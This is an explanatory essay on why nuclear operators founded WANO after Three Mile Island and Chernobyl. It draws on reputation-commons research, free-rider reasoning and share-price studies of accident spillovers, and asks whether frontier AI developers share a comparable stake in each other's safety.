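# Why nuclear operators founded WANO, and whether AI developers have a similar shared stake

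## Nuclear operators, two accidents and the association they founded

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is a non-profit body whose members run the world's commercial nuclear power plants. Members send teams of engineers to inspect one another's reactors, exchange reports of faults and near misses, and keep the inspection results confidential. Western and Soviet-bloc operators founded WANO in Moscow on 15 May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl accident. Their stated reason was that no operator could be safe alone. According to WANO's official history, Chernobyl had made it clear that "an event at one plant impacted every plant".

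If that reasoning is right, companies can have a selfish interest in each other's safety, and a voluntary association can act on it. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, might have the same interest. Four of them set up their own safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the nuclear operators stood to lose and how far that risk explains WANO's existence.

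### Operators, designers and regulators

An operator is the company or state body that runs a nuclear power plant. It employs the control-room staff, maintains the equipment and supplies the electricity. It has usually bought its reactor from another organization. The American firm Babcock and Wilcox, for example, designed the reactors at Three Mile Island but did not run them. A regulator is the government agency that licenses the plant, writes the rules and sends inspectors, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the United States.

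Under the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), the operator, as licence holder, has prime responsibility for safety and cannot delegate it, whatever duties the designer and builder also have. Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the NRC, gives the practical reason that the operator controls what happens in the plant. *The global nuclear safety regime* (Meserve, 2009) describes the regulator's job as defining and enforcing the operator's responsibilities.

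Most nuclear operators in the 1980s did not compete for customers. A typical American utility was the only supplier in its territory and charged prices approved by a state commission. Japan also had regional monopolies. The operators in France and in England and Wales were state-owned, and ministries ran the plants in the Soviet Union. This made cooperation easier than it would be among rivals. An engineer in Ohio could explain a maintenance problem to an engineer in Bavaria without giving away market share, and a utility could not expect to gain customers when another had an accident.

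### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stopped working. The reactor shut down automatically. Pressure in its cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to lower it but then stuck open. The control-room instruments showed the valve as closed. No gauge measured the water over the core, so the staff relied on the level in a neighbouring tank. This misled them, and they cut back the emergency cooling water. The core overheated and partly melted. Very little radioactivity escaped. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* puts the average dose to the two million people in the area at about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray.

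The accident still changed the rules for every American plant. The NRC imposed new requirements on equipment, staffing and training, and increased the number of its resident inspectors to at least two per plant. A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny also found that similar valves had failed before. *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* (Blandford and May, 2012) reports that there had been eleven other such failures and that nobody had spread the news through the industry.

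Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, had RBMK reactors. Most reactors need a moderator, which slows neutrons down to keep the chain reaction going, and a coolant, which carries off the heat. In most Western reactors water does both jobs, so the reaction weakens if the water boils away. An RBMK uses graphite as the moderator and water as the coolant, which the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* describes as a unique combination among power reactors. When the water turns to steam, the graphite still slows neutrons, and because steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction can speed up. This effect is called a positive void coefficient. The extra power then boils more water, which can raise the power further. The RBMK also lacked the strong, sealed containment building that had kept the radioactivity in at Three Mile Island.

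In the early hours of 26 April 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's Unit 4 were testing a turbine generator with the reactor at low power and too few control rods left in the core. The rods had a design flaw that meant an emergency shutdown could begin with a surge in power. Each had a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons, and when a fully withdrawn rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly strengthened the reaction there. The shutdown may well have destroyed the reactor, according to the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a reassessment that moved much of the blame from the staff to the design. Power shot up to around 100 times the reactor's rated capacity, explosions wrecked the unit, and radioactive material spread across Europe.

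Engineers had seen this flaw before as well, in 1983 at Ignalina, an RBMK plant in Lithuania. The chief design engineer informed the other RBMK plants and said design changes would follow, but he made none, and the plants did not adopt the procedures he recommended in the meantime. Apparently many people believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

### INPO, WANO and the IAEA

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the American operators' own safety body. It evaluates and rates plants and circulates lessons from faults. The utilities began setting it up before the Kemeny Commission reported. On 5 September 1979, Loftness (1979), of the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute, sent the NRC's chairman a draft paper on the new institute, which already had a steering committee under Bill Lee of Duke Power. INPO's *our history* dates its formal establishment to December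 1979, though, and presents it as a response to the commission's recommendations. Membership is voluntary, but *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

WANO applies roughly the same idea worldwide, and its founders modelled it on INPO. They signed its charter in Moscow in May 1989. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) counted 150 authorities from 31 countries at the ceremony and listed two aims, preventing accidents and improving the industry's public image. WANO now has more than 125 members, which operate more than 460 reactors. It has a head office in London, regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, and a support centre in Shanghai. Its governing board still includes the head of Russia's state operator, Rosenergoatom, alongside the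 president of INPO and a senior executive of the French operator EDF.

WANO is separate from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), though the two are easily confused. The IAEA dates from 1957 and belongs to the United Nations system, and its members are states, whereas WANO's are operators. The IAEA works to keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons and publishes safety standards. It can inspect a plant for safety only if the government concerned invites it. The IAEA's *Operators*, a short guide to networks of operators, describes WANO as neither a regulator nor directly associated with governments. That is accurate, though governments own several of WANO's largest members.

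### What states lose and what operators lose

States and operators have different reasons to fear a nuclear accident in another country. Radiation can cross a border, contaminate a state's farmland and expose its people, which is why governments have signed conventions on early warning and mutual assistance. A state's risk depends on distance, wind and rain, and even a country with no reactors faces it if its neighbour runs one.

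An operator can lose its business after an accident whose fallout never reaches it. The public turns against nuclear power, and a government then cancels planned plants, closes working ones or demands expensive changes to all of them. Blandford and May include among Chernobyl's lessons that an accident's effects on health and the environment can be regional, while its effect on plans for new nuclear plants is global. The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, for example, spurred Germany to close its own reactors.

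Nuclear plants are especially exposed to this kind of loss because so much of their cost comes before they generate any electricity. An operator forced to shut a plant early has already spent that money and loses the years of income that were supposed to repay it.

Below, "stake" means the operator's commercial stake. It overlaps with the government's stake where the state owns the plants, as in the Soviet Union, because one government is then responsible for both the land and the reactors. Even there, a ministry with a nuclear programme to defend has something to lose that the rest of the government does not.

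### The argument in four premises

WANO's founders did not write their reasoning out as a proof. Reconstructed, it needs four claims:

1. An accident at one plant costs every operator.
2. The cost is large enough that each operator gains by improving the others' safety.
3. Operators can find each other's weaknesses if they can speak candidly.
4. Members will act on the findings without legal compulsion.

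People in the industry constantly repeat the claim about cost. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, wrote in his foreword to the IAEA's *The Safety of Nuclear Power* (1992) that an accident anywhere "affects the public's view of nuclear power everywhere". INPO's *Member Services* advertises membership in an industry "where the reputation of one affects the reputation of many". WANO (2026) repeated the point on Chernobyl's fortieth anniversary. These statements are good evidence of what the industry believes, or wants its members to believe, but the evidence for what an accident abroad costs a given company has to come from share prices, closures and new rules. In 1986, Western operators ran different reactors in different ways and, as Blandford and May observe, could have dismissed Chernobyl as somebody else's technology. The claim is true only if the public and politicians don't make that distinction.

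Some arithmetic shows why an operator might care so much about other companies' plants. In 1988 the IAEA's safety advisers set a target for existing reactors of no more than one accident with severe core damage in 10,000 years of operation. If each of today's 460 reactors exactly met that target, such an accident would happen somewhere in the world about every 22 years, and a company with one reactor would own the damaged one in only 1 case out of 460. Accidents elsewhere would make up most of that company's expected loss unless an accident at its own reactor cost it more than 459 times as much as one elsewhere. Real plants differ in their risks, and not every damaged core would alarm the public equally, so the figure is only an illustration. But it suggests that a fairly small spillover, meaning harm to one firm from an event at another, can add up when there are hundreds of reactors.

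It does not follow that each operator will pay to help the others. Helping is worth the money to a single operator only if

*reduction in the chance of an accident × that operator's own loss from it > cost of the help*

The other hundred-odd members enjoy the same reduction whether they contribute or not, so each is tempted to free-ride by leaving the expense to others. Spending on safety can easily be worthwhile for the industry as a whole but not for any one company. INPO may be facing a version of this problem now. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a US government pilot programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. This is weak evidence, since many of the newcomers have nothing built to inspect and some say they may join later. Still, an industry veteran whom Camacho quotes expects such firms to question any cost that does not directly help their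 profits.

The two accidents offer somewhat different lessons about candour. Three Mile Island is a clear case for sharing information, because there had been eleven earlier failures and no system for passing the warning on. Visiting engineers from other plants might have spread the warning if their hosts had told them about such failures, and hosts admit more when they do not expect publicity. This is the case for confidential peer review, in which a team drawn mainly from other operators inspects a plant and reports to its management and not to the public. The Ignalina warning is more awkward for WANO's argument, because somebody found the flaw and informed the other plants, but the reactors were not changed. Better communication might have helped the control-room staff at Chernobyl, who did not know about the rod effect, but the larger failure was that nobody with the power to fix the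 rods did so.

The premise that operators will act without being compelled therefore needs the most evidence. WANO cannot fine a member or shut a reactor. Blandford and May argue that because WANO lacks real authority, it mainly shares information, which they call necessary but insufficient. INPO has no legal power to close a plant either, but they note that insurers use its ratings to set premiums and investors use them to judge utility stocks, so a bad rating costs an American operator money. They say WANO can offer no comparable incentive.

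The four premises can fail separately. Operators might share a large loss and still free-ride, or inspect each other honestly and then ignore the results. WANO can serve as a precedent for frontier AI developers only if all four premises also hold for them. Unlike the nuclear operators of the 1980s, AI developers compete for the same customers, so an accident at one could send business to the others, and a candid account of a weakness could help a rival.

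## How one company's accident can harm other companies

After Three Mile Island, INPO's founding chairman said of the American operators, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." The remark appears in Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of American nuclear safety after the accident. Researchers have also studied other industries, especially chemicals, to see how one company's accident harms the rest.

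### Shared reputations and shared sanctions

The management researchers King, Lenox and Barnett (2002) called the public reputation that firms in an industry share a "reputation commons". A few careless firms can damage it for all of them, just as a few careless crews can ruin a fishery. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, explain that such a commons exists when one firm's conduct changes what people think of another firm or the whole industry, but not when people can judge a firm separately from its rivals.

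In *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, the economist Tirole (1993) models a group's reputation as the average past behaviour of its members. This reputation matters because outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly, so they use what they know about the group to fill in what they don't know about the individual. They could ignore the group if they saw each member's whole record, but if they saw none of it, no member would have a reason to protect the group's reputation.

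In Tirole's model, some people never cheat, some always do, and the rest cheat when they benefit from it. A clean record is worth less to someone whose group is under suspicion, because employers suspect that they have missed some past cheating. A single burst of cheating can therefore permanently damage a group's reputation, as newcomers inherit the suspicion, find that they don't benefit from honesty, and start to cheat as well. A brief crackdown does not reverse this.

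The model fits nuclear power only loosely because severe accidents are too rare for anyone to judge operators by an average. Yue and Ingram point out in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem* that people give extreme events disproportionate weight when forming an impression of a group. They add that firms in one industry tend to use similar technology and management, and that outsiders often can't tell them apart with reasonable effort. After BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, one index of the energy industry's reputation fell by 25 per cent, although the accident was BP's alone.

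Judging one firm by another's accident is sometimes reasonable. When firms use the same equipment, an accident at one is evidence about the others. Valves like the one at Three Mile Island had failed before, so people who became more worried about other American plants in 1979 had good reason to.

Firms can also suffer when outsiders know which of them is to blame. A shared sanction is a penalty, such as a new rule or a ban, that falls on a whole industry because of one firm's failure. Barnett and King note that governments find a common policy easier to administer than a separate one for each firm, and that it leaves less room for corruption. The NRC, for example, had plenty of information about each American plant, but its new requirements after Three Mile Island still applied to all of them. Ignorance can also lead to a shared sanction, as when the US government charged all chemical companies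 a fee towards cleaning up old toxic waste dumps because it could not establish which of them had contributed to the dumps.

These two kinds of harm have different remedies. A careful firm that suffers because the public doesn't know it is careful can publish its record or pay an independent auditor to certify it. Neither helps much if a government decides to close every reactor. To avoid that, an operator has to prevent the accident or persuade the government not to punish every operator for it.

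An accident can also bring competitors new customers. Yue and Ingram cite a study of American brewing in which a ban on alcohol in one state led to more breweries in the states next door. When too many neighbouring states had bans, though, the number of local breweries fell because the trade had begun to look illegitimate. In other industries, rivals have lost on balance. Barnett and King cite work by Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), who found that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1 per cent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. Nuclear operators had regional monopolies, so they could not expect to gain customers from another operator's accident.

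### Why a shared loss does not make companies act

An example with invented figures shows how free-riding can leave every operator worse off.

Suppose there are 100 operators, each with one plant and a 1 in 10,000 chance every year of a severe accident. An accident costs the plant's owner $10 billion and each of the other 99 operators $0.2 billion. A safety programme costing $1.2 million a year halves the chance of an accident at one plant, which is a reduction of 1 in 20,000. When one operator adopts it, the expected savings each year are:

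*for the owner: $10 billion ÷ 20,000 = $0.5 million*

*for the other 99 together: 99 × $0.2 billion ÷ 20,000 = $0.99 million*

The programme costs $1.2 million and saves the industry as a whole $1.49 million, so it is worth having. But the owner pays the full cost and saves only $0.5 million.

If all 100 operators adopt the programme, each saves $0.5 million through its own spending and $0.99 million through everyone else's. Each spends $1.2 million to save $1.49 million, so all are better off than if nobody had adopted it. But any one operator would gain more by dropping out while the others kept paying. The table shows one operator's net gain in millions of dollars a year, compared with nobody adopting the programme.

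| | The other 99 adopt | The other 99 do not |
|---|---|---|
| This operator adopts | +0.29 | −0.70 |
| This operator does not | +0.99 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, the operator is $0.7 million better off without the programme. Since all 100 face the same choice, they are likely to end up with no programme. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neeman, Öry and Yu (2017), in *The Benefit of Collective Reputation*, found the same temptation to free-ride even in a model with only two firms, whose customers could not tell them apart.

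An operator has no more reason to pay for the programme when its accidents cost other operators more. If each accident cost every other operator $2 billion instead of $0.2 billion, one operator's programme would save the others $9.9 million a year, but its owner would still save $0.5 million and pay $1.2 million, because it does not bear the others' losses. Being hostages of each other therefore gives operators a reason to want the others to be careful, but no reason to be more careful themselves.

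The operators can agree that each will adopt the programme on condition that the others do. The deal doesn't need all 100 operators. With 72 members, each member ends up $0.01 million better off than with no programme. The 28 outsiders gain $0.72 million each without paying anything, which strains the arrangement. But if members will continue only while there are at least 72 of them, each has some reason to stay, since one departure would end the programme.

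Such a deal needs monitoring, because a member could promise to adopt the programme and then secretly not spend the money on it. The other members could not detect this from the accident record, because a plant's chance of avoiding a severe accident over 40 years is 99.6 per cent without the programme and 99.8 per cent with it. They can find out only by inspecting the plant.

Inspection is not enough by itself, either. Some cost has to follow when inspectors find that a member has broken its promise. For the threat to work in this example,

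*chance of detection × penalty > $0.7 million a year*

If inspectors catch half the members who cheat, the penalty has to exceed $1.4 million. Instead of a fine, losing a valuable service or the respect of their peers could be enough, if members really mind losing it.

In the example, each new participant's safety efforts add the same benefit, but reputation may not work that way. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies* (2014), a study of European chlorine companies after critics accused them of being unsafe, argues that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning roughly that the worst performer sets the level for everyone. The worst firm would then have more reason to improve, because it depends on the reputation it is holding down. Careful firms would still want to inspect it, because they would have less reason to spend anything until they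 were sure that it would improve too.

### Monitoring among New York's banks

The New York Clearing House Association is a fairly encouraging example of rivals solving this problem. It began in 1853 as a service for settling payments between banks. The banks also shared a reputation, because depositors could not judge the health of any one bank. When some banks failed, people rushed to withdraw their money from others, and these runs could ruin sound banks.

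At first the association pooled its members' reserves. Prudent banks got no reward for contributing, while reckless ones could take bigger risks knowing the pool was there. From the 1870s it instead issued loan certificates during panics, which banks could use in place of cash to settle with each other. Banks that needed help paid between 6 and 10 per cent interest, so the banks that lent to them made a profit.

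The association also required its members to report their condition every week, and it could audit their books at any time. It could suspend or expel a bank that refused to share the burden in a crisis. Yue and Ingram report an estimate that membership cut a bank's failure rate by 56 per cent, after allowing for the possibility that safer banks were more likely to join.

Banks could evidently cooperate while competing for depositors. But the association had only 50 to 60 members while it regulated the market, all in one city, and bankers understood each other's assets. Members also depended on it for a daily service and for emergency credit, so expulsion was a serious threat. Yue and Ingram contrast this with global industries whose members can hardly monitor each other, and note that modern antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors may impose together.

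The association also made the panic of 1907 much worse by refusing to help trust companies, which had begun to compete with banks for deposits and which it did not admit as members. Even when an association withholds its benefits from outsiders, their failures can still hurt its members. Nuclear operators would face a similar problem if they expelled the owner of a dangerous plant, because their inspectors would lose access to the plant that worried them most.

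### Chemical companies before and after Bhopal

Spillovers could exist, and companies might struggle to act on them. Barnett and King measured spillovers in the American chemical industry before and after it set up its own joint programme.

On 3 December 1984 a toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Other chemical companies soon felt the effects. A trade magazine reported that insurers were balking at covering anything associated with chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public. The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on safety, pollution and dealings with local communities. The association issued the first codes late in 1989 and made participation a condition of membership from 1990.

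Barnett and King used an event study, which estimates how far an event moved share prices away from what the general market would predict. They first worked out how closely each company's shares had followed the market over roughly the previous 250 trading days. From this they calculated an abnormal return for each day after an accident:

*abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)*

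Here *a* and *b* come from the company's earlier share prices, and *b* measures how strongly its shares usually move with the market. Adding up the abnormal returns over five days gives an estimate of how much the accident changed investors' valuation of the company.

The sample had 735 firms with chemical operations. A search of newspapers and wire services from 1980 to 2000 found 359 possible accidents, and Barnett and King could establish the essential details of 123. They left out 15 that had injured nobody, 15 that coincided with other company news, and Bhopal because it was so extreme, which left 92. The average accident injured three or four employees, and about a quarter of the accidents killed someone.

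The companies that had the accidents lost about 1 per cent of their share value on average. For other companies with a plant in the same branch of the industry, the loss after an average accident depended on the period:

| Period | Loss to other companies |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal | about 0.3 per cent |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care | about 1.1 per cent |
| After Responsible Care began | negligible |

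The middle figure is remarkably large. In the late 1980s, an accident apparently cost uninvolved companies about as much, in proportion to their value, as accidents over the whole two decades cost the companies responsible. The figure also suggests that the size of a spillover can change within an industry. One catastrophe can make the public and investors react more strongly to much smaller accidents afterwards.

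The figure for the years before Bhopal is less reliable because only about 4 per cent of the observations come from that period. With some 330 companies observed per accident, that probably means about four accidents. The decline after 1989 might also have had other causes. Barnett and King tested whether concern about Bhopal had faded over time and found no significant effect, but a before-and-after comparison in one industry can't rule out the effects of everything else that changed.

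The comparison between members and non-members is more informative about Responsible Care. Before the programme, an accident at a member of the trade association hurt other companies more than an accident at a non-member did, by about 0.8 percentage points. That difference disappeared once the programme was running. Members were containing the damage from their own accidents, which benefited the whole industry, but they gained no special protection themselves. When another company had an accident, members' shares did no better than those of companies outside the programme.

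This is the same pattern as in the invented example, where most of the benefit from one operator's spending goes to others. It is therefore unclear why any company paid to take part, and Barnett and King say their study does not explain it. They mention a suggestion that large chemical firms can put pressure on their suppliers because chemical companies buy so much from each other, but the only evidence for this is a few anecdotes.

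They also call themselves "agnostic" on whether these spillovers drove companies to create the programme, and the losses they measured may look too small to justify the trouble. They do think that fear of a larger accident was part of the motive, and people in the industry said so too. Their article's conclusion makes the stronger claim that a worsening commons problem led to the programme. The timing fits that account, but share prices can't establish executives' motives.

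Share prices also can't show why the spillovers shrank. Barnett and King favor communication as the explanation. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, spent millions on advertising and coordinated their response when something went wrong, so a new accident may have alarmed people less. Better conduct is a less likely explanation, because King and Lenox had found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members cut their pollution no faster than non-members.

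This finding weakens the hope that a shared reputation will make an industry safer, because companies that fear for their reputation can try to improve the public's impression of them and leave the hazard largely unchanged. WANO keeps its inspection results confidential, so its inspections are less useful for this purpose. If peer review protects the reputation of nuclear operators, it presumably does so mainly by preventing accidents.

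### Joining the others or keeping a distance

When an industry's reputation is damaged, a company can work with its rivals to repair it or try to persuade people that it is different from them. Winn, MacDonald and Zietsma (2008), in *Managing Industry Reputation*, call these collective and competitive reputation management. Collective management includes codes of conduct, joint research and advertising through a trade association. In competitive management, a company advertises its own record or changes its practices to stand apart from its rivals.

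A company can best distance itself from its competitors when outsiders can check that it behaves differently, but good conduct alone may not be enough. Activists campaigned against Nike and Starbucks over working conditions at their suppliers, although conditions at their competitors' suppliers were no better and sometimes worse. Yue and Ingram add that campaigners may even prefer to target a responsible company, since it is more likely to give in.

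Companies can also find it hard to form an association. After investigators exposed a sweatshop in El Monte, California, in 1995, some clothing companies tried to form an alliance against such practices. Their competitors suspected them of seeking a commercial advantage, and the efforts failed. An association that does get started may attract the companies with the worst records, because they gain the most from a respectable label. This is another reason to inspect companies both before and after admitting them.

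Companies also change their minds about whether to act together. Winn and colleagues followed forestry and salmon farming in British Columbia through two decades of attacks by environmental and indigenous groups. The forestry companies at first ignored the criticism and had protesters arrested. When public trust collapsed, they jointly paid for a $1 million advertising campaign and founded a second industry association to handle public relations. In 1998 some forestry companies began to act separately from the rest of the industry, and in 2003 some salmon farming companies did the same. Winn and colleagues found that companies broke away partly to survive, not only to get ahead of their rivals.

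After Chernobyl, a Western nuclear operator could point out that its reactors were different, but that would reassure only people who believed it. It could also try to make another Soviet accident less likely, which would require Soviet operators to let its engineers into their plants.

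## What accidents elsewhere cost nuclear operators

Investors had to decide within days of Chernobyl whether Western reactors were different enough for the accident not to matter. Share prices show how they judged American utilities. For state-owned operators with no traded shares, the evidence has to come from governments' later decisions to build, cancel or close reactors.

### Measuring the effect of a single accident

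A utility's share price depends on what investors expect it to earn over many years, so a fall after another operator's accident partly reflects their guesses about future rules, delays and closures. Event studies subtract the movement of the whole market, which was large after Chernobyl. The S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by 2.8 per cent in the week ending 1 May 1986 (Aktar, 2005, *A Comparison of the Effects of the Chernobyl and Three Mile Island*).

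Researchers have to choose how many days to count. A short window can miss news that comes out slowly, as it did at Three Mile Island, while a long one picks up unrelated news.

Nuclear accidents are also harder to study than chemical ones. Barnett and King could average over 92 chemical accidents, so unrelated news tended to cancel out. A study of Chernobyl has only one accident, so anything else that moved utility shares that week, such as a change in interest rates, would look like an effect of the accident. Adding more companies is of limited help because their shares move together. In *The Effect of the Japan 2011 Disaster on Nuclear and Alternative Energy*, Ferstl, Utz and Wimmer (2012) found an average correlation of 0.72 between Japanese nuclear operators' daily share movements after removing the influence of the market, and they allowed for this in their tests. Comparing nuclear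 operators with utilities that have no reactors also helps, since a change in interest rates would affect both.

### Three Mile Island

Bowen, Castanias and Daley (1983), in *Intra-Industry Effects of the Accident at Three Mile Island*, followed 83 American utilities. According to Aktar's summary, the companies had lost 4 per cent on average after five weeks, and those with at least 20 per cent of their capacity in nuclear plants had lost 6.6 per cent. Those with reactors from Babcock and Wilcox, which had designed Three Mile Island, had lost only slightly more, at 6.9 per cent. Investors evidently did not treat the accident as mainly a problem with one company's reactors, although they came to see Babcock and Wilcox's customers as especially risky.

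A later paper, *More on the Impact of the Three Mile Island Nuclear Accident*, objects that adding up abnormal returns this way can mislead. But Hill and Schneeweis (1983) reached a similar result with monthly data on 64 utilities. As Ferstl and colleagues report, the nuclear companies lost value in the month of the accident and the month after, while the other utilities' losses were too small to distinguish from chance.

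Aktar compared the losses of 88 utilities over the first four trading days. Each additional 10 percentage points of nuclear capacity was associated with a further loss of about 0.5 per cent. Building a nuclear plant added about 1.4 per cent to the loss, and existing trouble with regulators added about 2.6 per cent.

The accident also affected what utilities paid to borrow, which matters a great deal to a company building a reactor. Barrett, Heuson and Kolb (1986), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Utility Bond Risk Premia*, studied the extra return that investors demanded for holding utility bonds instead of safer ones. This premium rose across the industry, even for companies without reactors, and rose more for companies with them. The additional rise did not depend on how many nuclear plants a company had, so lenders apparently drew cruder distinctions than shareholders did.

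The insurers of nuclear plants fared better. Davidson and Thornton (1985), in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Stock Returns*, found no significant fall in the share prices of companies in the American nuclear insurance pool.

### Chernobyl

Chernobyl is a better test of the WANO founders' claim because the accident happened in another country, to a type of reactor that American utilities did not use. Aktar examined 99 of these utilities over three trading days, from 28 to 30 April 1986. On average they lost 2.1 per cent relative to the market, or more than $7 billion in total. The losses varied widely, and some companies belong to more than one of these groups:

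| Utilities | Number | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear plants or plans | 37 | −0.2% (not significant) |
| Less than 20% nuclear | 11 | −1.6% |
| 20 to 40% nuclear | 13 | −1.9% |
| More than 40% nuclear | 6 | −2.6% |
| Building nuclear plants | 27 | −4.5% |
| Already in trouble with regulators | 17 | −5.6% |

The last group includes companies waiting to hear whether state commissions would let them charge customers for a nuclear plant. These companies, and those with unfinished reactors, had already spent the money and still needed official permission to earn it back. Public Service Company of New Hampshire, for example, had invested more than $1.3 billion in a reactor at Seabrook. Problems with the evacuation plan had delayed the reactor's opening, and Chernobyl made it harder to argue for relaxing evacuation rules. The company's shares fell 7.5 per cent.

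Unfinished plants may also explain a result from Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1993). They sorted 71 utilities by the nuclear share of their capacity and found that partly nuclear companies, with less than 20 per cent, lost more than heavily nuclear ones. If investors feared for existing reactors, the heavily nuclear companies should have lost more. But Public Service Company of New Hampshire and United Illuminating, two hard-hit companies with stakes in Seabrook, look lightly exposed when only working reactors are counted, at 10 and 8 per cent nuclear capacity.

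Aktar thinks the earlier researchers chose their categories badly, which seems plausible. But in a simple comparison, the differences between Aktar's own small, medium and large nuclear groups are too small to be reliable. The link with nuclear capacity becomes clear only after allowing for construction and regulatory trouble. Each additional 10 percentage points of nuclear capacity is then associated with a further loss of about 0.4 per cent, much as it was after Three Mile Island.

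The studies disagree about companies without reactors. Aktar found almost no effect on them, but Kalra and colleagues found losses in every group, as did Fields and Janjigian (1989) over the 20 days after the accident. If utilities with no nuclear plants also lost value, some of the decline may have had other causes. But Fields and Janjigian found larger losses among nuclear companies, and that difference is harder to explain without Chernobyl.

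Investors probably feared new regulation more than a similar accident in America. After Three Mile Island, utilities with reactors near large populations seem to have lost more than others, though the evidence is fairly weak. After Chernobyl, Aktar found no such pattern and concluded that investors expected the regulatory burden to fall evenly on all nuclear plants. That burden would be a shared sanction on companies whose reactors could not have failed in the same way. Aktar also reports that the US government raised the nuclear industry's liability for an accident from $665 million to $7 billion after Chernobyl.

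### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Ferstl and colleagues measured the effect on nuclear operators in four countries, counting the first week and the next four weeks separately:

| Operators | Number | First week | Next four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | −9.9% | −15.3% |
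| Japan without TEPCO | 8 | −3.0% | −8.9% |
| Germany | 2 | −6.4% | +1.2% |
| France | 1 | −6.3% | +3.7% |
| United States | 17 | −3.2% | +1.3% |

The evidence is strong for Japan in the first week, whether or not TEPCO is included. It is weak for France and Germany, and the American figures could easily be due to chance. *Contagion effects in the electric utility industry following the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Basse Mama and Bassen, 2013) also found large losses in Japan that seemed to last, and fairly small losses in Europe that soon passed.

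Other Japanese operators also faced direct costs. On 13 April, news came out that the government might cap TEPCO's liability and ask other utilities to help pay compensation. The shares of every other nuclear operator in the Japanese sample fell significantly that day, while TEPCO's did not. The authorities also closed most of the country's reactors for inspection. *The Great East Japan Earthquake and Stock Prices* (Jaussaud, Nivoix and Rey, 2015) reported that only 2 of 54 were working. *The Great East Japan Earthquake’s Effects on Electric Power Companies’ Financial Situation*, which covers ten Japanese power companies from 2007 to 2016, found that their finances deteriorated severely by most of its measures.

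In Europe, the effect depended heavily on national policy. Betzer, Doumet and Rinne (2011), in *How Policy Changes Affect Shareholder Wealth*, studied the 20 trading days after the earthquake. On the first day, the German government announced that it would shut almost half of the country's reactors, initially for three months. Shares in three German operators fell 3.3 per cent that day and were down 3.5 per cent at the end of the period. Switzerland stopped plans for three new reactors, and Swiss power companies lost 16 per cent. Austrian companies, which had no nuclear plants and could expect higher electricity prices once German reactors closed, gained almost 16 per cent.

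French companies lost 5.6 per cent in the same study, although their government continued to support nuclear power. Betzer and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty after the accident, but much of the loss may have had nothing to do with Fukushima. Shares in the French operator EDF fell 5.8 per cent over 5 and 6 April, when the government had just announced a policy of low electricity prices. Ferstl and colleagues left those two days out of their figures for EDF for that reason.

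### Cancelled plants, referendums and phase-outs

Share prices give only an early estimate, and governments sometimes take years to decide what an accident means for their own reactors.

After Three Mile Island, American regulators delayed licences and utilities cancelled plants. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) cites an estimate of nearly 100 cancelled orders and reports that no new construction began for about 30 years. In Sweden, the accident led to a referendum and a decision to abandon nuclear power by 2010, but about two-thirds of the country's reactors were still operating at the end of that year.

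Italy closed its remaining nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl. Finland shelved its plans for a new reactor and did not start building one until 2005. Germany decided to phase out nuclear power in 2000 and Belgium in 2003, but these decisions came so long after Chernobyl that other causes must have contributed.

Governments made decisions faster after Fukushima. In June 2011 the German parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022. Italy had been planning to return to nuclear power, but its government imposed a moratorium within two weeks of the accident, and voters rejected the plan in June. The Japanese cabinet agreed in 2012 to give up nuclear power but set no date, and Japan has since restarted some of its reactors.

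Csereklyei estimated the overall effect of accidents on reactor construction, using data on 31 countries from 1965 to 2009. She predicted how much reactor capacity a country would start building each year from its energy consumption and its construction starts the year before, then tested whether countries started less than predicted after an accident. She found that Three Mile Island had a large effect in the United States, but she found no worldwide effect. Chernobyl reduced construction worldwide, and in several countries the effect lasted until the data ended in 2009.

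The size of the reduction is much less certain. Csereklyei says that countries would have had 82 per cent more new capacity under construction without Chernobyl, but this misreads a coefficient of −0.82 on a logarithmic scale. Taken at face value, that coefficient means 56 per cent less construction than there would have been without the accident. In a version of the model that allows for a general downward trend, the reduction is 42 per cent. Even these figures are shaky, because in at least half of the observations a country started no reactors, and percentages work badly when so many values are zero.

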